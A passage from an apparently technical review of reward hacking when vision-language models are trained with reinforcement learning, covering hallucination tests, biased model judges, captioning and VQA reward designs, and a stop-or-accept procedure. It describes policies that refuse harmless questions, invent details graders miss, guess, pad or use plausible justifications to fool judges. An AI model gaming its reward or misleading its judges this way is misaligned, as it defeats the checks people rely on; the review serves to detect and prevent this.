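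POPE is also close to saturated, with seven of Hong and Quan's nine models above 85%, and some of its labels are wrong. *Mask What Matters* (2026) uses RePOPE, a corrected version of the COCO questions that drops ambiguous cases. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a newer and broader test, leaves more room for improvement. It found hallucination rates of 27.7% for GPT-5.2, 32.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and 32.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Their rates were lower on the existence of objects, which is what POPE tests, at 14.5%, 22.0% and 14.0%.

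### Removing or replacing the image

A policy that answers equally well without the image is working from the question alone. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from three benchmarks, and all seven open models fell to near chance. However, two of the models did not need much of the image. Deleting a random 75% of the image tokens, the vectors that carry the picture into the language model, lowered their scores on POPE by only about 3 points.

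Accuracy without the image depends on the questions as well as the policy. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) used questions that people could not answer from general knowledge or phrasing. Six open models answered the basic version of these questions correctly 40% to 69% of the time with the image and 5% to 9% without it. Guessing gets half of POPE's yes/no questions right, so developers should compare accuracy without the image to chance.

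Replacing the image with a black rectangle also tests whether the policy makes up an answer when it has no visual information. Hong and Quan did this with 1,000 questions. Qwen3-VL-32B made up an answer for 1.1% of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 45.8% and Molmo2-4B for 99.4%. The last two, however, had almost the same accuracy with the real images (72.1% and 71.3%).

To find the cause, Hong and Quan measured how much more probable the black image made statements such as "The image is completely black", and how far it shifted the probabilities of the words in the answer. Over all nine models, the results were:

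- 5.6% of cases: such statements became little or no more probable, so the model seemed not to register the missing picture.
- 18.6%: the model registered it, but the answer's probabilities hardly moved, which suggests that the wording determined the answer.
- 28.1%: both measures moved, and the model still made up an answer.
- 47.8%: both moved, and the model refused or said that the image was blank.

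Preference training can lead a model to make up answers about images that show nothing. Hong and Quan trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with DPO to prefer its answers to real images over its answers to black ones. Accuracy fell by only one point, but the share of made-up answers to black images rose from 45.8% to 99.7%. A developer who tracked accuracy alone would have missed this rise. Hong and Quan attribute it to the model memorising the preferred text without tying it to the picture.

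Without such a comparison, a made-up answer is weak evidence about the reward. The model can answer some questions from prior knowledge, such as what a named investment company does, and a model that never saw a black image in training may not have learned to refuse.

### Changing one thing in the picture

Counterfactual pairs keep the question the same and change the part of the image that determines the answer. Lan and colleagues took POPE questions whose correct answer was "yes" and used an image generator to replace the object with an unrelated one. The correct answer became "no", but Qwen3-VL models still answered "yes" 27% to 35% of the time, Gemma-3-12B 50% and LLaVA-1.5-7B 63%. When they blacked out the object along its exact outline, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "yes" 94% of the time, compared with 99% for the intact image. This result is weaker evidence because the silhouette may still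 reveal what the object is.

HallusionBench also includes questions about original and edited images. On any such benchmark, a policy can't score well by always saying "yes" if a pair counts as correct only when both answers are right.

A failure on an edited image shows that the rest of the scene influenced the model's answer more than the object did. Pretraining can teach a model to expect a laptop on a desk. The image editor may also have left traces of the old object, so people should check a sample of the edited images.

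SpuriVerse tests models on misleading cues that occur naturally, such as an umbrella that leads a model to call a sunny day rainy. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, began with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human annotators picked out 194 errors that a misleading cue seemed to explain. For each error, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the cue than without it.

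None of the 15 models tested beat chance (40.7%) on the original 124 images. The best scored 37.9%, although the same models scored 64% to 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Part of the shortfall comes from the selection, since GPT-4o had misjudged every original image. These scores are from 2025, and today's models may do better. A failure shows that the policy depends on a cue that is usually but not always reliable. The 15 models were not trained on a common reward, so the weakness probably comes from their data. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated images with some of the cues raised its accuracy on other cues from 35.2% to 78.4%, but reduced its overall performance by 14%.

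### Corrupting one kind of input

Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modality Fault Lines* that removing an input altogether changes the task. Their test, SCEval, instead damages one or more of the inputs (text, pictures and sound) in 273 examples, leaving the question and correct answer unchanged. At the highest severity, visual noise reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 84.2% to 73.6%, and deleting words from the text reduced it to 72.6%. Low resolution and blur made little difference to most of the 14 models. Human checkers discarded damaged pictures and recordings they could no longer interpret, including over a third of those at the highest severity. The remaining examples are probably easier, so SCEval may understate the harm from some kinds of damage.

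The effects of damaging both the visual and text inputs did not simply add up. With heavy visual noise, all 14 models did worse when the text was slightly damaged than when it was badly damaged. Kang and colleagues suggest that models may rely on text that looks intact, though they did not test this explanation.

If visual noise causes a large drop in accuracy for a policy under training, the policy's use of the image is fragile. A smaller drop after training is not necessarily an improvement, because a policy that ignored the image would show no drop at all. Noise also destroys information that any model would need. It is therefore more informative to compare the trained policy's drop with the SFT model's, alongside accuracy on the clean images.

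### Choosing an oracle

If one model serves as both training judge and oracle, a policy that exploits its errors will score well on both. Yao and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-235B in both roles in one of their chart experiments. All of their policies also came from the Qwen3-VL family.

Model judges often favour text from their own model family. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models caption 4,500 images and grade one another's captions. After adjusting for caption quality and how generously each model graded, all 12 favoured their own captions. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured other LLaVA models. Combining several graders reduced the bias. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) found the same self-preference in 11 models that graded one another's conversations. The models gave themselves an average advantage of 2.6 points, but the weakest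 model's advantage was 12.9.

*MemLens* (2026), however, found no sign that Qwen3-VL-235B favoured Qwen models when judging answers to questions about long multimodal histories. The model's verdicts matched the human consensus 93.6% of the time, but it accepted 29 answers that people rejected and rejected only 2 that people accepted.

Developers should count such false acceptances separately because a policy can learn to cause them. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 judges the same answers with and without a short justification. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers without the justification and 29.7% with it. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points because the judges also rejected fewer correct answers, which means they had become more lenient rather than worse at telling right from wrong. If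 the task doesn't require an explanation, developers can remove it before the oracle grades the answer.

Suppose the true hacking rate rises from 20% to 30% during training, while the policy's more persuasive style reduces the share of hacks the oracle detects from 90% to 60%. The measured rate is 18% both before and after training.

The oracle should also pass the image-removal test. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found that removing the image lowered six judges' accuracy by less than 5 points. On one benchmark, GPT-4o went from 66.5% to 65.5%. The judges tended to choose the more informative answer, and their accuracy was 32 to 61 points lower when that answer was wrong. An oracle with this bias would reward the same invented details as a flawed proxy. As a remedy, Zou and colleagues have the judge first correct the candidate answers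 against the image, then compare each with the corrected version.

Human audits catch errors that automatic judges share. People should check answers the oracle accepted as well as those it flagged. For example, if the oracle flags 300 of 1,000 answers, and people confirm hacks in 80% of a sample of the flagged answers and find them in 6% of a sample of the others, the estimated hacking rate is 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.06, or about 28%. The audit has to include late checkpoints, because the oracle's error rate may change as the policy's style changes.

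A single quality score can hide a trade-off between hallucination and omission. AMBER reveals it by measuring hallucination and coverage separately. If both fall, the policy may just be describing less. Results for individual questions also matter because, in an average score, gains on many easy images can outweigh serious failures on a few, such as those with small text or crowded scenes.

### When to stop, repair or accept

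The following procedure uses these measurements to decide what to do with a run. The numbers are starting points, not established standards.

1. Before training, choose an oracle independent of the reward and set aside two groups of images, one for monitoring and one for the final test. Run the SFT model twice on the monitoring images to see how much the results vary by chance. Set limits for hallucination, omission and refusal.
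2. At each checkpoint, compare the policy with the SFT model. Stop the run if the proxy reward rises while the oracle's score falls by more than chance variation at two checks in a row, or if any of the limits is exceeded.
3. After stopping, have people read the 100 answers whose proxy reward has risen most, beside the SFT model's answers to the same prompts.
4. If most of the 100 are sound, recheck the oracle before blaming the reward. If they contain new failures, repair the reward with pairs that mark those failures as rejected, and restart from the SFT model. If the SFT model made the same errors, look first at its training data and vision encoder.
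5. If the run finishes, or an earlier checkpoint looked good, test the best checkpoint on the second group of images. Accept it if people prefer its answers to the SFT model's, hallucination and omission both stay within their limits, new hacks do not outnumber the ones removed, and the adversarial tests show no clear decline. If no checkpoint passes, keep the SFT model.

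## How well the defences work for image captioning

Most of the regularisers and training limits described above have been tested only on text. But for captioning, several groups have redesigned the reward and then trained a policy on images with full reinforcement learning. Their results suggest that broken grammar is fairly easy to prevent. Reducing hallucination without increasing omission is much harder, because a policy can nearly always avoid errors by describing less.

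### Broken grammar and repetition

To stop a captioner trained on CLIPScore from writing broken sentences, *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) adds a term for grammar. It attaches a small network, the grammar head, to CLIP's text encoder to estimate the probability g(c) that a caption c is well formed. Human captions from COCO serve as the good examples, and copies with words repeated, removed, inserted, swapped or shuffled serve as the bad ones. The text encoder and the grammar head train together on this task and on CLIP's original matching task. For an image I, the reward is then

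reward = 2 × CLIPScore(I, c) + g(c)

The study trained a small captioner on human captions and continued with reinforcement learning under several rewards. For a photograph of aeroplanes seen through an airport window, the results were:

- CIDEr: "a window of an airport with planes on the runway"
- CLIPScore alone: a caption that mentions planes and fog, repeats "outside a terminal window" and ends in "motion position area motionn"
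- CLIPScore with the grammar term: "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal"

The last caption is a proper sentence and mentions the wet weather that the CIDEr-trained captioner missed, but it wrongly describes the planes as parked on the terminal. The grammar term also led to some loss of detail. In a street scene, it removed a garbled ending, but the caption no longer mentioned the restaurant or the red brick building.

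The automatic measures follow the same pattern. Adding the grammar term raised the captions' CIDEr score from 11.2 to 71.0, still well below the 110.3 of a captioner trained only to imitate human captions. In a retrieval test, a CLIP model ranked the right photograph first for 42.5% of captions with CLIPScore alone, 35.8% with the grammar term and 29.5% for human captions. Since CLIP also supplied the reward, some of the advantage over human captions may come from exploiting CLIP.

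Ten annotators compared captions for 50 images. They preferred the captioner trained with the grammar term in 51.0% of comparisons with the CIDEr-trained captioner, which they preferred in 30.8%. Against the captioner that only imitated human captions, the grammar-term captioner led by 49.0% to 41.8%. With about 500 judgements, that lead could plausibly be due to chance. The annotators did not compare it with a captioner trained on CLIPScore alone, so the evidence for the grammar term itself comes from the metrics and the sample captions. Unlike Ma and colleagues' repaired metric, the grammar head was trained only on artificially damaged captions.

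Grammar seems to matter less when the policy is a modern vision-language model. *VCap* gives its text-quality score a weight of only 0.01, and removing that score lowered the average results on two caption benchmarks by 0.1 and 0.3 points. The score also guards against a different exploit by penalising captions that include self-assessment, such as a claim that every element has been described, which might mislead a judge.

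### Separate rewards for accuracy and detail

A fluent captioner still has to balance accuracy against detail. *Painting with Words* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate reward model for each. Its method, FeedQuill, uses a language model to split every response into the smallest statements that make sense on their own, then several open vision-language models to check each statement against the image. The accuracy model learns from preference pairs that favour the response with the larger share of correct statements, and the detail model learns from pairs that favour the response with more statements, correct or not. PPO then maximises the sum of the two models' scores.

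The sleeping dog example shows why both measures are necessary. If the accurate caption contains seven units, all correct, then a caption that adds a nonexistent cup on the windowsill has nine, of which seven (78%) are correct. "An animal indoors" has two, both correct. Scoring by the share of correct units ties the vague caption with the accurate one, while scoring by the number of units ranks the caption with the cup first. Only a combination of the two measures can rank the accurate caption above the other two.

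Ye and colleagues tried each reward alone on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. DeCapBench, their own benchmark, scores detailed captions for both accuracy and completeness.

| Reward | LLaVA-Bench, 7B | DeCapBench, 7B | LLaVA-Bench, 13B | DeCapBench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 24.5 | 72.8 | 25.6 |
| Share of correct units | 67.3 | 25.2 | 74.3 | 26.2 |
| Number of units | 46.2 | 10.0 | 56.9 | 15.1 |
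| Both | 76.0 | 34.5 | 78.3 | 37.7 |

Rewarding only the number of units made both models much worse, which Ye and colleagues attribute to not constraining accuracy. Rewarding only the share helped slightly. Combining the two rewards improved the smaller model's DeCapBench score by 10 points.

DeCapBench resembles the reward, however. It too splits captions into units, and it counts correct units that are missing from the reference caption:

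recall = (matched units + correct extra units) / (reference units + correct extra units)

If the reference has 20 units and a caption matches 8, recall is 40%. Ten correct extra units, however trivial, raise it to 18/30, or 60%. A policy trained to write many correct units therefore has an advantage on this benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter model also improved on CHAIR, which does not use units. The share of its captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 47.8% to 5.1%.

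A reward model trained on FeedQuill's preference pairs also transferred well, averaging 75.2% accuracy over six other preference datasets, including POVID (93.2%) and RLHF-V (71.9%). Reward models trained on one of those six averaged between 54.6% and 64.5%, even though each average includes the dataset the model was trained on. To explain the gap, Ye and colleagues point to hidden patterns that artificial edits leave in datasets such as POVID. FeedQuill avoids these patterns by comparing unedited responses.

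*VCap* confirms that both kinds of reward are needed, using a prompted judge in place of the two reward models. An ablation on an 8-billion-parameter captioner removed one score at a time. Without the correctness score, factuality on the CapMAS benchmark fell from 81.5 to 76.0, about its level before reinforcement learning (76.3). Without the completeness score, recall on DeCapBench fell from 58.8 to 55.3, again about the starting level (55.6), while factuality hardly changed. Neither removal caused a collapse like the one from FeedQuill's unit count, probably because the completeness score rewards covering facts that the image supports, whereas the unit count rewards false statements as much as true ones.

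### Rewarding captions that answer questions

Xing and colleagues trained the same policy with two learned scorers. UnifiedReward pushed it towards very short captions, and a general VLM judge pushed it towards long, rambling ones. The question-answering reward used in CapRL and CapRL++ avoided both problems.

Two precautions make this reward harder to game. In *CapRL++*, Yang and colleagues keep only questions that a vision-language model answers correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. They also shuffle the answer options and average the results over eight rounds. With a single round, the captioner's average score fell from 48.3 to 47.3. They attribute the drop to the answering model's preference for certain option positions.

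The table compares the rewards on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The scores give the percentage of benchmark questions that a text-only model answered correctly from the captions.

| Captioner | Average | Charts (ChartQA) | General perception (MMStar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, no reinforcement learning | 39.9 | 65.6 | 46.4 |
| 3B, UnifiedReward | 38.4 | 54.9 | 45.4 |
| 3B, VLM judge | 42.5 | 71.4 | 47.7 |
| 3B, question answering | 48.3 | 80.5 | 55.0 |
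| 72B, no reinforcement learning | 48.3 | 80.2 | 55.0 |

With the question-answering reward, the small captioner matched a model 24 times its size. The comparison puts the VLM judge at a disadvantage, though, because the judge was the same 3-billion-parameter model as the policy. The gap between the two rewards was narrower in a video experiment with a newer model as judge, where the average score rose from 41.2 to 44.7 with the judge's reward and to 47.5 with the question-answering reward.

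This test also has the same form as the reward. On HAT, a benchmark that scores captions differently, the captioner's coverage rose from 59.3 to 73.7 but its factuality only from 79.3 to 80.5. Accuracy fell on video, where precision for descriptions of actions dropped from 81.5% to 70.5% while recall rose from 23.9% to 40.6%. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to longer captions, which contain more small errors and more correct details that the reference captions lack. Their reward kept captions from becoming too short, but it improved completeness far more than accuracy.

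*VCap*, which comes from outside the CapRL group, reports a similar imbalance. CapRL scored 63.8 for factuality on CapMAS, the lowest of nine systems, while its coverage was within five points of the best. The systems start from different models, so the reward may not be the cause.

### How a policy could exploit the questions

Yang and colleagues describe the correctness signal as hard to hack, but a policy can still exploit it somewhat, for instance by inventing details that no question covers. If the questions about the dog photograph concern the dog, the sofa and the laptop, a caption can invent a cup on the windowsill without lowering its correctness score. The policy is not given the questions, so it cannot predict which inventions are safe for a given image, but over many images it can learn which kinds of detail the questions rarely cover.

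The reward also encourages the policy to guess details rather than omit them. Suppose the policy cannot identify the brand of the laptop, and its best guess has a 40% chance of being right. If the caption omits the brand, the answering model has to pick one of four options and is right about 25% of the time. If the caption states the guess as fact, the answer is right 40% of the time. Guessing therefore raises the expected reward, although most such captions will be false. A developer could let the answering model decline to answer when the caption omits the detail, and subtract a point for each wrong answer. Stating a guess would then raise the expected reward only if the guess was more likely right than wrong.

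Length also remains a weakness. The length term that Yang and colleagues added gives the full score to anything up to 2,048 tokens and falls to zero at 3,072, so it does not penalise padding until a caption reaches roughly 1,500 words.

Asking three questions per image instead of one did little to improve the measured quality of captions, though it might leave less room for invented details. The average rose from 40.6 to 48.0 with one question and to 48.5 with three. That average is also based on questions, so it would not reveal false details that no question covers.

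### Comparing captions claim by claim

*ClaimDiff-RL* measures false claims and omissions separately before combining them into a reward. Gemini 3 Pro, the judge, compares the policy's caption with a reference caption in three steps:

1. It lists the concrete differences between the captions, such as whether the laptop is open.
2. It checks each difference against the image and decides whether one caption, both or neither is right.
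3. It labels each error with a type and a severity: 1 for style, 2 for missing or incomplete details, and 3 for false claims.

The three severities carry weights of 1, 1.25 and 1.6. Let E_p be the weighted total of errors in the policy's caption, E_r the total for the reference, D the number of differences, and W the largest weight, 1.6. The method offers two rewards:

- relative: ½ − ½ · (E_p − E_r) / (W · D)
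- policy-only: 1 − E_p / (W · D)

The fraction in the relative reward is limited to the range −1 to 1. The relative reward exceeds one half when the policy's caption has fewer or milder errors than the reference. The policy-only reward ignores the reference's errors but still uses the reference to find the points of comparison.

Suppose the judge finds four differences between the captions for the dog photograph. The policy's caption includes a cup that isn't there (1.6) and omits the laptop (1.25), so E_p is 2.85. The reference contains one false claim, so E_r is 1.6. The relative reward is 0.40 and the policy-only reward is 0.55. If the policy drops the cup, three differences remain and the rewards rise to 0.54 and 0.74. If it then adds a correct detail that the reference omitted, they rise to 0.63 and 0.80.

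In that last step, the relative reward rises mainly because the reference now has another error, while the policy-only reward rises only because the laptop error is spread over more differences. A policy could exploit this by adding minor true details that the judge counts as differences, making each of its errors weigh less.

Two further rules target evasion. If the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral score instead of full marks, so a short or noncommittal caption cannot win by leaving nothing to compare. The hedging penalty covers phrases such as "possibly" or "red or orange". The judge already treats hedging as an error when the image is clear, and a program then multiplies the reward by

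exp( −0.1 × max(0, hedges − free hedges) )

A caption can contain one hedge per 90 words without penalty. A 180-word caption with five hedges is three over the limit and keeps 74% of its reward. Hedging phrases made up 1.75% of the policy's words without the penalty and 0.89% with it. *ClaimDiff-RL* acknowledges that a policy could still learn to hedge in other words, because the program searches for a fixed list of expressions.

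### Results against a single overall score

The experiment varied only the reward. The policy, Qwen3-VL-32B, first trained on captions that Gemini had written for two million images. It then trained with GRPO on 10,000 of those images, with eight sampled captions per image. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on Capability, a public captioning benchmark. It shows the average across nine categories and separate scores for three of them.

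| Reward | Average | Number of objects | Spatial relations | Text in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 69.5 | 44.1 | 57.9 | 95.4 |
| Overall score, no reference | 65.8 | 31.1 | 55.6 | 91.5 |
| Overall score, with reference | 67.9 | 37.0 | 57.2 | 93.8 |
| Claims, policy-only | 69.3 | 45.6 | 59.0 | 93.0 |
| Claims, relative | 71.5 | 49.8 | 64.2 | 95.4 |

In the runs with an overall score, captions became shorter and less complete while the training reward rose quickly. The policy's ability to report the number of objects declined most. The claim-based rewards rose more slowly and produced longer captions. With the relative reward, the policy scored higher than Gemini, its judge, on number (49.8 against 48.5) and spatial relations (64.2 against 62.8), though Gemini's average was higher, at 75.7.

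The policy-only reward left the average almost unchanged. Training with either claim-based reward still required early stopping. *ClaimDiff-RL* used the checkpoint at step 200 for every reward because performance declined with further training.

### The trade-off between hallucination and omission

A developer can change the severity weights to choose how many omissions to accept in exchange for fewer hallucinations. *ClaimDiff-RL* tested three settings of the relative reward, without the hedging penalty, on 160 images with human captions. A fact counts as missing if it is in the human caption but not in the policy's caption.

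| Weights (style, omission, false claim) | Hallucinations per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Moving from equal weights to the middle setting removed about two hallucinations for every fact lost, and the next step removed about 1.75. No setting improved both measures, so the choice depends on how the captions will be used. Someone writing descriptions for blind users may want fewer false claims, while an image search index may benefit from more detail.

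An overall score does not show how heavily the judge weighs hallucination against omission. The prompts for the overall scores told Gemini to penalise hallucination more than omission but did not specify by how much. That instruction may explain some of the captions' brevity. The claim-based prompt also ranks hallucination as more serious, but the developer sets the ratio of the two penalties. A run with an overall score and equal penalties would help to separate the effect of the instruction from that of the scoring format.

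### One model as writer, judge and examiner

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the SFT captions and the references, judged the captions during training, and counted the errors in the 160-image test, so that test is not an independent check. The Capability results are more reliable evidence because they come from a separate benchmark.

Three human experts checked about 300 of Gemini's verdicts in the test and agreed with 87%. This suggests that most of the errors Gemini reported were real. It gives little information about the errors Gemini missed, which are the ones a policy exploiting the judge would learn to make.

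Agreement with a second judge, GPT-5.2, was weaker. Across captions, the rank correlation between the two judges' counts was 0.54 for hallucinations and only 0.33 for missing facts. For hallucinations, it was 0.65 on the SFT model's captions but about 0.45 on captions from the two policies trained with claim-based rewards. *ClaimDiff-RL* suggests that reinforcement learning removes the obvious errors and leaves subtle ones, on which judges disagree more. The same drop would occur if the policies had learned to write errors that Gemini tends to miss. Having people annotate the trained policies' captions without starting from Gemini's list could distinguish the two explanations.

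Gemini reports many more errors when it has the human reference caption. With the reference, it reported 1.52 hallucinations and 0.80 missing facts per caption. Without it, the figures for the same captions fell to 0.97 and 0.44. A judge that misses so many errors when it has only the image is easier to exploit, which fits the poor result of the reward without a reference.

### Credit for each clause

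Policies can learn to describe less even without an exploitable judge. *Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this behaviour when the reward came from a table of object labels. A vision-language model marked each of 160 kinds of object as present or absent in 5,000 COCO photographs. People checked samples and refined the instructions until fresh samples contained no errors. During training, a program only has to look up the objects that a caption mentions.

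GRPO lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's combined score for accuracy and coverage on AMBER from 76.5 to 69.9, and DAPO, a GRPO variant, lowered it to 61.1. The average number of separate facts in the models' detailed descriptions also fell, from 41.6 to 31.7 with GRPO and 24.3 with DAPO.

Long and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the way GRPO distributes credit. Every word in a response shares the same credit. In "A brown dog sleeps on a grey sofa, while a cup of coffee steams on the windowsill", the false cup also makes the correct dog and sofa less likely in future captions. Their method, SCAPO, scores each clause separately and applies the score only to the words in that clause:

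- a clause that mentions an absent object gets a penalty, whatever else it contains
- a clause whose listed objects are all present earns a reward, mostly for objects not mentioned before
- a clause with no listed object gets a small penalty

SCAPO raised the AMBER score to 82.8, mostly by increasing coverage from 64.0% to 73.2%. The hallucination rate barely changed (4.9% to 4.8%). Rewards for whole responses improved one measure at the expense of the other. When the reward penalised only hallucination, the hallucination rate fell to 4% but coverage collapsed. When it combined accuracy and coverage, coverage rose but so did hallucination, to 17%. SCAPO also changes what the reward measures, for example by penalising clauses without objects, so assigning credit separately may not explain the whole improvement.

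The labels also limit what the reward can check. Long and colleagues repeated the training with COCO's original, sparser labels. Coverage rose from 64.3% to 78.8% when measured with those labels, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% with the denser ones. The policy had mainly learned to name objects that the sparser labels covered. A reward that uses labels for 160 kinds of object can check more, but it still cannot distinguish a closed laptop from an open one.

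Claim-based rewards and credit for each clause could work together. *ClaimDiff-RL* judges each claim separately but combines the verdicts into one score for the whole caption. Applying each verdict to the words that make the claim would let the policy keep the correct parts of a flawed caption, including attributes such as colour that object labels do not cover.

### Long captions and human judgement

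*VCap* reports the largest human evaluation of these rewards, and its trained captioner did well. A judge model compared captions from five systems for 500 images and listed apparent omissions and errors. Human annotators then decided which of these were real.

| Captioner | Confirmed omissions | Confirmed errors | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, trained on the two-part reward | 4,137 | 494 | 1,511 |
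| Seed 2.0 Pro | 4,289 | 442 | 497 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6,964 | 576 | 446 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7,997 | 996 | 372 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9,749 | 593 | 351 |

The trained captioner made few errors for captions of that length, so it did not gain coverage simply by inventing details. But it used three times as many words as Seed 2.0 Pro and had only 4% fewer omissions. The procedure also favoured it, because the judge found each caption's omissions by comparing it with the other four. The many facts in the longest captions could therefore add to the other systems' omission counts but not to their own.

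The reward agreed with the human ranking of two captions for the same image 61.1% of the time, averaged over all pairs of systems. *VCap* compares this with 50% for random choice, but it counts ties as agreement, which would raise the chance level. The annotators were also not asked to judge whether a 1,500-word caption was worth reading. The reward does little to encourage shorter captions, because conciseness is only part of the text-quality score, which has a weight of 0.01.

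## How well the defences work for visual question answering

Many visual questions have known answers, so a VQA reward can be stricter than a caption reward. However, a policy may still get wrong answers past the answer check or reach correct answers without using the image.

### Three rewards for the same questions

Yao and colleagues tested how much a reward's information affects hacking. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The questions came from four public safety benchmarks. A large language model labelled each question as harmless, risky or ambiguous, and also wrote the reference answers. The three rewards are all fixed rules, and each subtracts 0.01 points per word:

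- **Outcome only**, the refusal-friendly reward described earlier: a program searches the response for refusal phrases such as "I cannot". Refusing a risky question earns 3 points and answering it loses 3. Answering a harmless question earns 1.5 points and refusing it loses 1.5.
- **Answer-aware:** smaller scores for refusing and answering, plus 3√c, where c is the share of the reference answer's words that the response contains.
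- **Evidence-aware:** the answer-aware reward, plus up to 0.75 points for mentioning things on a list of what the image shows, minus up to 1.6 points for words found neither on the list nor in the reference answer.

The outcome-only reward favours refusal when the policy can't tell whether a question is risky. Refusing has the higher expected reward when 6p > 3(1 − p), where p is the probability that the question is risky, so the threshold is one third. Of the 649 unambiguous training questions, 234 (36%) were risky, so a policy that couldn't tell risky questions from harmless ones would get more reward by refusing them all. The per-word penalty adds to the problem, because it cancels the 1.5 points earned by a helpful answer of 150 words.

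The answer-aware reward's scores for refusing and answering imply almost the same threshold (36%), so any improvement on clear questions probably comes from its crude comparison with the reference answer. For example, if the reference is "The dog is sleeping on the sofa", the false response "The dog is watching a video on the sofa" contains five of the reference's six distinct words and gets 2.74 of the 3 points.

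### What the reference answer achieved

The table gives the hacking rate, in per cent, on 320 test questions that are clearly harmless or clearly risky. Qwen3-VL-235B was the judge.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Answer-aware | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Evidence-aware, keyword checks | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Adding the reference answer to the reward reduced hacking at every model size, and the 17-point drop for the smallest model is far larger than chance would explain. The 4-billion-parameter model with the answer-aware reward hacked slightly less than the 32-billion-parameter model with the outcome-only reward. The larger models may also have hacked less before reinforcement learning.

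With the outcome-only reward, the largest model's answers scored 0.64 points lower on average than the SFT model's, on a ten-point scale, and 54.9% of them scored lower. At most about half would score lower if the two models were equally good. With the answer-aware reward, the average rose by 0.22 points, but 26.4% of the answers still scored lower than before training. Yao and colleagues conclude that average improvement hides harm to individual answers, though some of that 26.4% is probably chance variation. The 8-billion-parameter model gives a clearer reason for caution, because its hacking rate fell to 14.5% but its average score was only 0.01 points above the SFT model's.

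The evaluation may favour the answer-aware reward. The judge also receives a reference answer, and most of its criteria for identifying reward hacking concern needless refusals and excessive caution. A policy trained to reuse the reference's wording will tend to give answers that fit the judge's reference and criteria, whether or not it interprets the image more accurately.

### Ambiguous questions

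Yao and colleagues added ambiguous questions to the training and test sets and repeated the training. The 2-billion-parameter model's hacking rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1% with the outcome-only reward, from 25.5% to 30.6% with the answer-aware reward and from 27.7% to 36.7% with the evidence-aware reward. The test set mixes 182 ambiguous questions with 330 clear ones. If the rates on clear questions stayed the same, the rates on ambiguous ones were about 58%, 40% and 53% respectively.

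They attribute the increase in hacking to the design of the rewards rather than the difficulty of the questions. This is plausible for the outcome-only reward, which gives 2 points for refusing an ambiguous question and 0.5 for answering it. But the answer-aware reward gives more for answering than for refusing, and hacking still rose by 5.1 points, compared with 5.5 for the outcome-only reward. Difficulty, or the judge's uncertainty about what counts as a needless refusal, must therefore explain part of the increase. The results with 4 billion parameters fit their explanation better, as hacking rose by 6.1 points with the outcome-only reward and 3.3 with the answer-aware one.

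### Whether checking visual evidence helps

The evidence-aware reward was meant to stop policies from claiming to see things that were not in the image, but hacking was 2.2 to 3.4 points higher with it than with the answer-aware reward. Yao and colleagues attribute this to policies that name objects to collect the bonus. The penalty could contribute as much, since it can subtract more than twice what the bonus adds. A correct answer that uses "napping" is penalised if the lists contain only "sleeping", whereas a false answer such as "The dog is sleeping on the laptop" may escape the penalty because all its words are listed. No run used the bonus or the penalty alone, so their separate effects are unknown.

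The increase is also small. For the 2-billion-parameter model, 2.2 points is about seven answers out of 320. The increase appeared at all four model sizes, which makes chance less likely to explain it, but all four were tested on the same questions, so their results are not independent.

For chart questions, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword lists with a VLM judge that rated each response as grounded, partly grounded or not grounded in the image. The hacking rate was 10.0% with the answer-aware reward alone and 8.5% with the judge's rating added. They conclude that visual evidence helps only if the verifier is reliable. However, the task changed along with the verifier, from safety questions to charts, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Distinguishing a 1.5-point difference from chance would also require roughly 2,900 questions per run, if the runs are treated as independent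 samples.

This experiment used the same judge for training and evaluation, so any blind spots affected both. The judge probably favoured plausible accounts over perceptually correct answers when the text conflicted with the image, a tendency that *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* finds in multimodal LLM judges.

Better-controlled evidence comes from text. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on medical questions with either a weak or a strong model as the verifier, then tested them on HealthBench, a benchmark independent of both verifiers. With the weak verifier, the score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong verifier, the score was still rising at the last checkpoint, where it reached 0.316. The weak verifier's rate of incorrect credit, as measured by a panel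 of stronger judges, began near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The pattern was the same for three sizes of policy, so a larger policy did not make up for a weak verifier.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison. It trains a 4-billion-parameter text model on one task against several deliberately degraded verifiers, while an exact program scores every response. The same design would suit questions about charts, where a program with the underlying data could check every value the model claims to read.

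### GRPO, RLOO and DAPO under an exploitable reward

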